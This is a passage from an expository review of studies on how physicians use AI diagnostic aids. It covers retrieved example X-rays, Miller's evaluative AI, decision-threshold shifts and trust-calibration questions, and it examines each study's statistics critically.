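A system can give the physician something to check instead of telling her how sure the AI is. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues, 2024) tested a display that shows the AI's diagnosis beside four X-rays from other patients in whom physicians had confirmed that diagnosis. The two factors are the AI finding suitable images and the physician recognising the same disease in her patient. If the AI is wrong, the patient's X-ray should look different from the four examples.

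The researchers recruited 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each diagnosed 12 chest X-rays by choosing from 14 options, and saw three X-rays with each of four displays. The AI was a neural network from 2017, and the researchers selected X-rays so that it was right on two-thirds of them.

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
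| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heatmap | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four typical X-rays | 69% | 27% |

Solomon and colleagues report that physicians had the highest overall accuracy, 70%, with the typical X-rays, but that figure covers only the cases in which the AI was right. Their table implies that accuracy across all cases was about 55% with the typical X-rays and 52% with the diagnosis alone. The confidence intervals overlap so much that this difference could easily be due to chance.

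Showing typical X-rays made no visible difference when the AI was wrong, although the comparison was meant to expose its mistakes. Each physician saw an average of one wrong suggestion with each display, and physicians got only 24% of those X-rays right without AI. As with the primary care physicians in the skin experiment, there were few right answers that wrong advice could change. The study could therefore have missed both a benefit from the typical X-rays and a good deal of over-reliance.

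Part of the problem may be that all four X-rays show the disease the AI suggested, and none are from a patient with a competing diagnosis.

The typical X-rays looked most useful when physicians had little confidence in their answers. In those cases, accuracy was about 30% with the typical X-rays, 15% with the diagnosis alone and 10% with the heatmap. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the display, so the low-confidence group may have included different cases for each display. The researchers did not report how long the comparison took.

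Requiring physicians to check an AI's work does not ensure that they will find its errors. The dermatology physicians who had to rate every citation before answering still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when the AI was wrong.

### Evidence for and against each diagnosis

All of these designs start from the AI's answer. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes starting from the physician's. He imagines two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always announces the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. Miller wants decision tools to be like Prudence, and calls this approach evaluative AI.

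Suppose a physician sees a white patch on an X-ray and suspects pneumonia. An evaluative AI might list the patient's fever as evidence for pneumonia and a shift of the neighbouring lung towards the patch as evidence against it. She could then ask for the evidence on a collapsed lung, but the AI would never choose between the two diagnoses.

Miller's reason is that an ordinary explanation requires the physician to work out why the AI gave its answer, as well as what is causing the patient's symptoms. He thinks people often skip the extra task. If the AI gives no verdict, the physician has none to follow. Making people answer before they see the AI's advice seems to help only a little. In experiments Miller cites with the general public, it slightly reduced over-reliance but did not measurably improve performance.

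One way to build such a tool is to calculate a weight for each piece of evidence:

**Weight of evidence** = log (how often the finding occurs with the diagnosis ÷ how often it occurs with the alternative)

Suppose a grey pattern occurs in 60% of melanomas and 20% of ordinary moles. The ratio is 3, and its natural logarithm, 1.1, is the pattern's weight in favour of melanoma. A symmetrical shape might occur in 30% of melanomas and 75% of moles, which gives it a weight of −0.9. If the two findings are otherwise unrelated, the weights add up to 0.2, which slightly favours melanoma before the physician considers how rare melanoma is. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool of this kind that shows positive and negative evidence for different skin cancer diagnoses.

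Showing a total for each diagnosis weakens the proposal, because a physician can simply pick the highest, which is much the same as following a recommendation. The individual weights can also be wrong, because the AI still has to determine which findings are present and how much they count.

Tests outside medicine give the idea some support. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people made more accurate decisions when shown evidence for and against each option than when given recommendations. They also relied on the AI less, though under-reliance rose slightly.

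In a later experiment, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 members of the British public to decide whether sets of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some worked alone, some received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, and others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. The groups were about equally accurate overall, so the researchers also looked at how much evidence people needed before they said the theme was present.

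They separated two quantities, using the hit rate H (how often people said yes when the theme was present) and the false-alarm rate F (how often they said yes when it was absent):

**Sensitivity** = Z(H) − Z(F)

**Threshold** = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

Z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A cautious radiologist might have 50% hits and 16% false alarms, and a less cautious one 84% hits and 50% false alarms. Both have a sensitivity of 1, so they are equally good at telling disease from its absence. But their thresholds are 0.5 and −0.5, so the second radiologist needs much less evidence to report disease.

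Recommendations lowered people's thresholds by between 0.19 and 0.34, depending on what came with them. Evidence without a recommendation made no clear difference. Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, because measuring only accuracy would not reveal it. The shift isn't necessarily harmful, since participants were generally reluctant to say yes, and a radiologist looking for early cancer may want a lower threshold. A more obvious drawback was that people took an average of 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they had to explore the evidence, compared with 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation.

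Miller accepts that his approach suits important, infrequent decisions that leave time for thought. It would therefore not suit much routine radiology, including the work of the hurried breast department that Lebovitz and colleagues observed.

### What clinicians did without a verdict

The experiment by Mastrianni and colleagues comes fairly close to a clinical test, although it concerned treatment rather than diagnosis. They asked 35 clinicians from six health systems to decide, under time pressure, whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians had either no AI help, a simulated AI's summary of the important patient information, or the same summary followed by a recommendation that was occasionally wrong.

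Clinicians did better with both the summary and the recommendation than without AI. The summary alone brought no clear improvement, but it was not measurably worse than the summary with a recommendation, so the experiment does not show which is better. Neither version slowed decisions. The recommendation appeared only at the end of each case, when many clinicians had already made up their minds, and some used it to check their decision. Others thought it lacked nuance and could bias them. The summary was simpler than what Miller proposes, since it did not give arguments for and against the clinician's own hypotheses.

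The review by Ud Din and colleagues includes a more relevant study, in which ten clinicians saw evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Their accuracy and trust calibration were better than with a standard single prediction. Ten people are too few to establish that the format helps, but the result justifies a larger test.

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025), in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, describe a study that was still collecting data when they published. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases with a single AI recommendation for each, then five with two competing diagnoses, each supported by a persuasive argument. Some participants get both diagnoses from one system, and others get them from two opposing systems. Everyone sees the single recommendations first, so practice could explain part of any improvement on the later cases.

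In that design the AI also chooses the two diagnoses, whereas Miller would let the physician name her own. If neither is right, a well-argued comparison of the two could distract the physician from the correct diagnosis, as GPT-4's list of five may have done in the case of the woman with the eye tumour.

### Asking physicians to judge the AI

A much simpler measure is to ask the physician whether she thinks the AI is right. Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024), in *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, tried this at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan in August and September 2023. Twenty physicians, most of them early in their careers, read 20 written cases based on real patients. Each case came with a list of ten possible diagnoses from AI Monshin, software that questions patients in the waiting room. The list included the right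 diagnosis in half of the cases. The physicians had three minutes per case to write down up to three diagnoses of their own.

Ten of the physicians also had to say whether they believed the right diagnosis was on the AI's list. They diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the ten who were not asked. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27), but there was no sign that the question helped. Answering it may also have used up some of the three minutes, and this extra time would not show up because the study fixed the time limit.

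The answers to the question show how little it did for trust calibration:

| | Right diagnosis on the AI's list | Right diagnosis missing |
|---|---|---|
| Physician judged the list correctly | 87 | 36 |
| Physician judged it incorrectly | 13 | 64 |

Physicians believed that the right diagnosis was on the list in 151 of 200 cases, although it was there in only 100. They recognised barely a third of the lists that lacked it. When they later estimated the AI's accuracy, those who had answered the question typically said 72.5%, and the others 45%. This difference could also be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the question made anyone more sceptical.

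Sakamoto and colleagues found that physicians gave the right diagnosis in 54.5% of the cases where they had judged the AI's list correctly and in 20.8% of those where they had not. The researchers take this as a sign that more precise trust calibration could improve accuracy.

This comparison does not show that the question helped, because every physician in it had answered the question. The right diagnosis was also on the list far more often in the cases that physicians judged correctly (87 of 123) than in those they judged incorrectly (13 of 77). A physician is more likely to write down the right diagnosis when it is on the screen. Suppose she does so in 60% of cases when it is on the list and 20% when it is missing, however well she judges the list. She would then be right in 48% of the correctly judged cases and 27% of the others, even though her judgment made no difference. The researchers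 adjusted for how common and typical each disease was, but not for whether the list contained it.

Physicians' knowledge could explain much of the rest. A physician who recognises appendicitis can write it down and see whether the AI has listed it, so her diagnosis makes her judgment of the AI accurate, rather than the reverse.

Nobody had told the physicians how often AI Monshin was right, and they got no feedback after each case. Sakamoto and colleagues plan a larger trial, which they estimate will need about 158 participants. They intend to tell physicians in the test group how accurate the AI is and to alert them when they trust it too much or too little. They also suggest a more specific question. Instead of asking whether the list is right, the software could ask which of the patient's symptoms the listed diagnoses fail to explain, because earlier research found that physicians benefited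 from looking for inconsistencies in a case but not from a general instruction to verify their own diagnosis.
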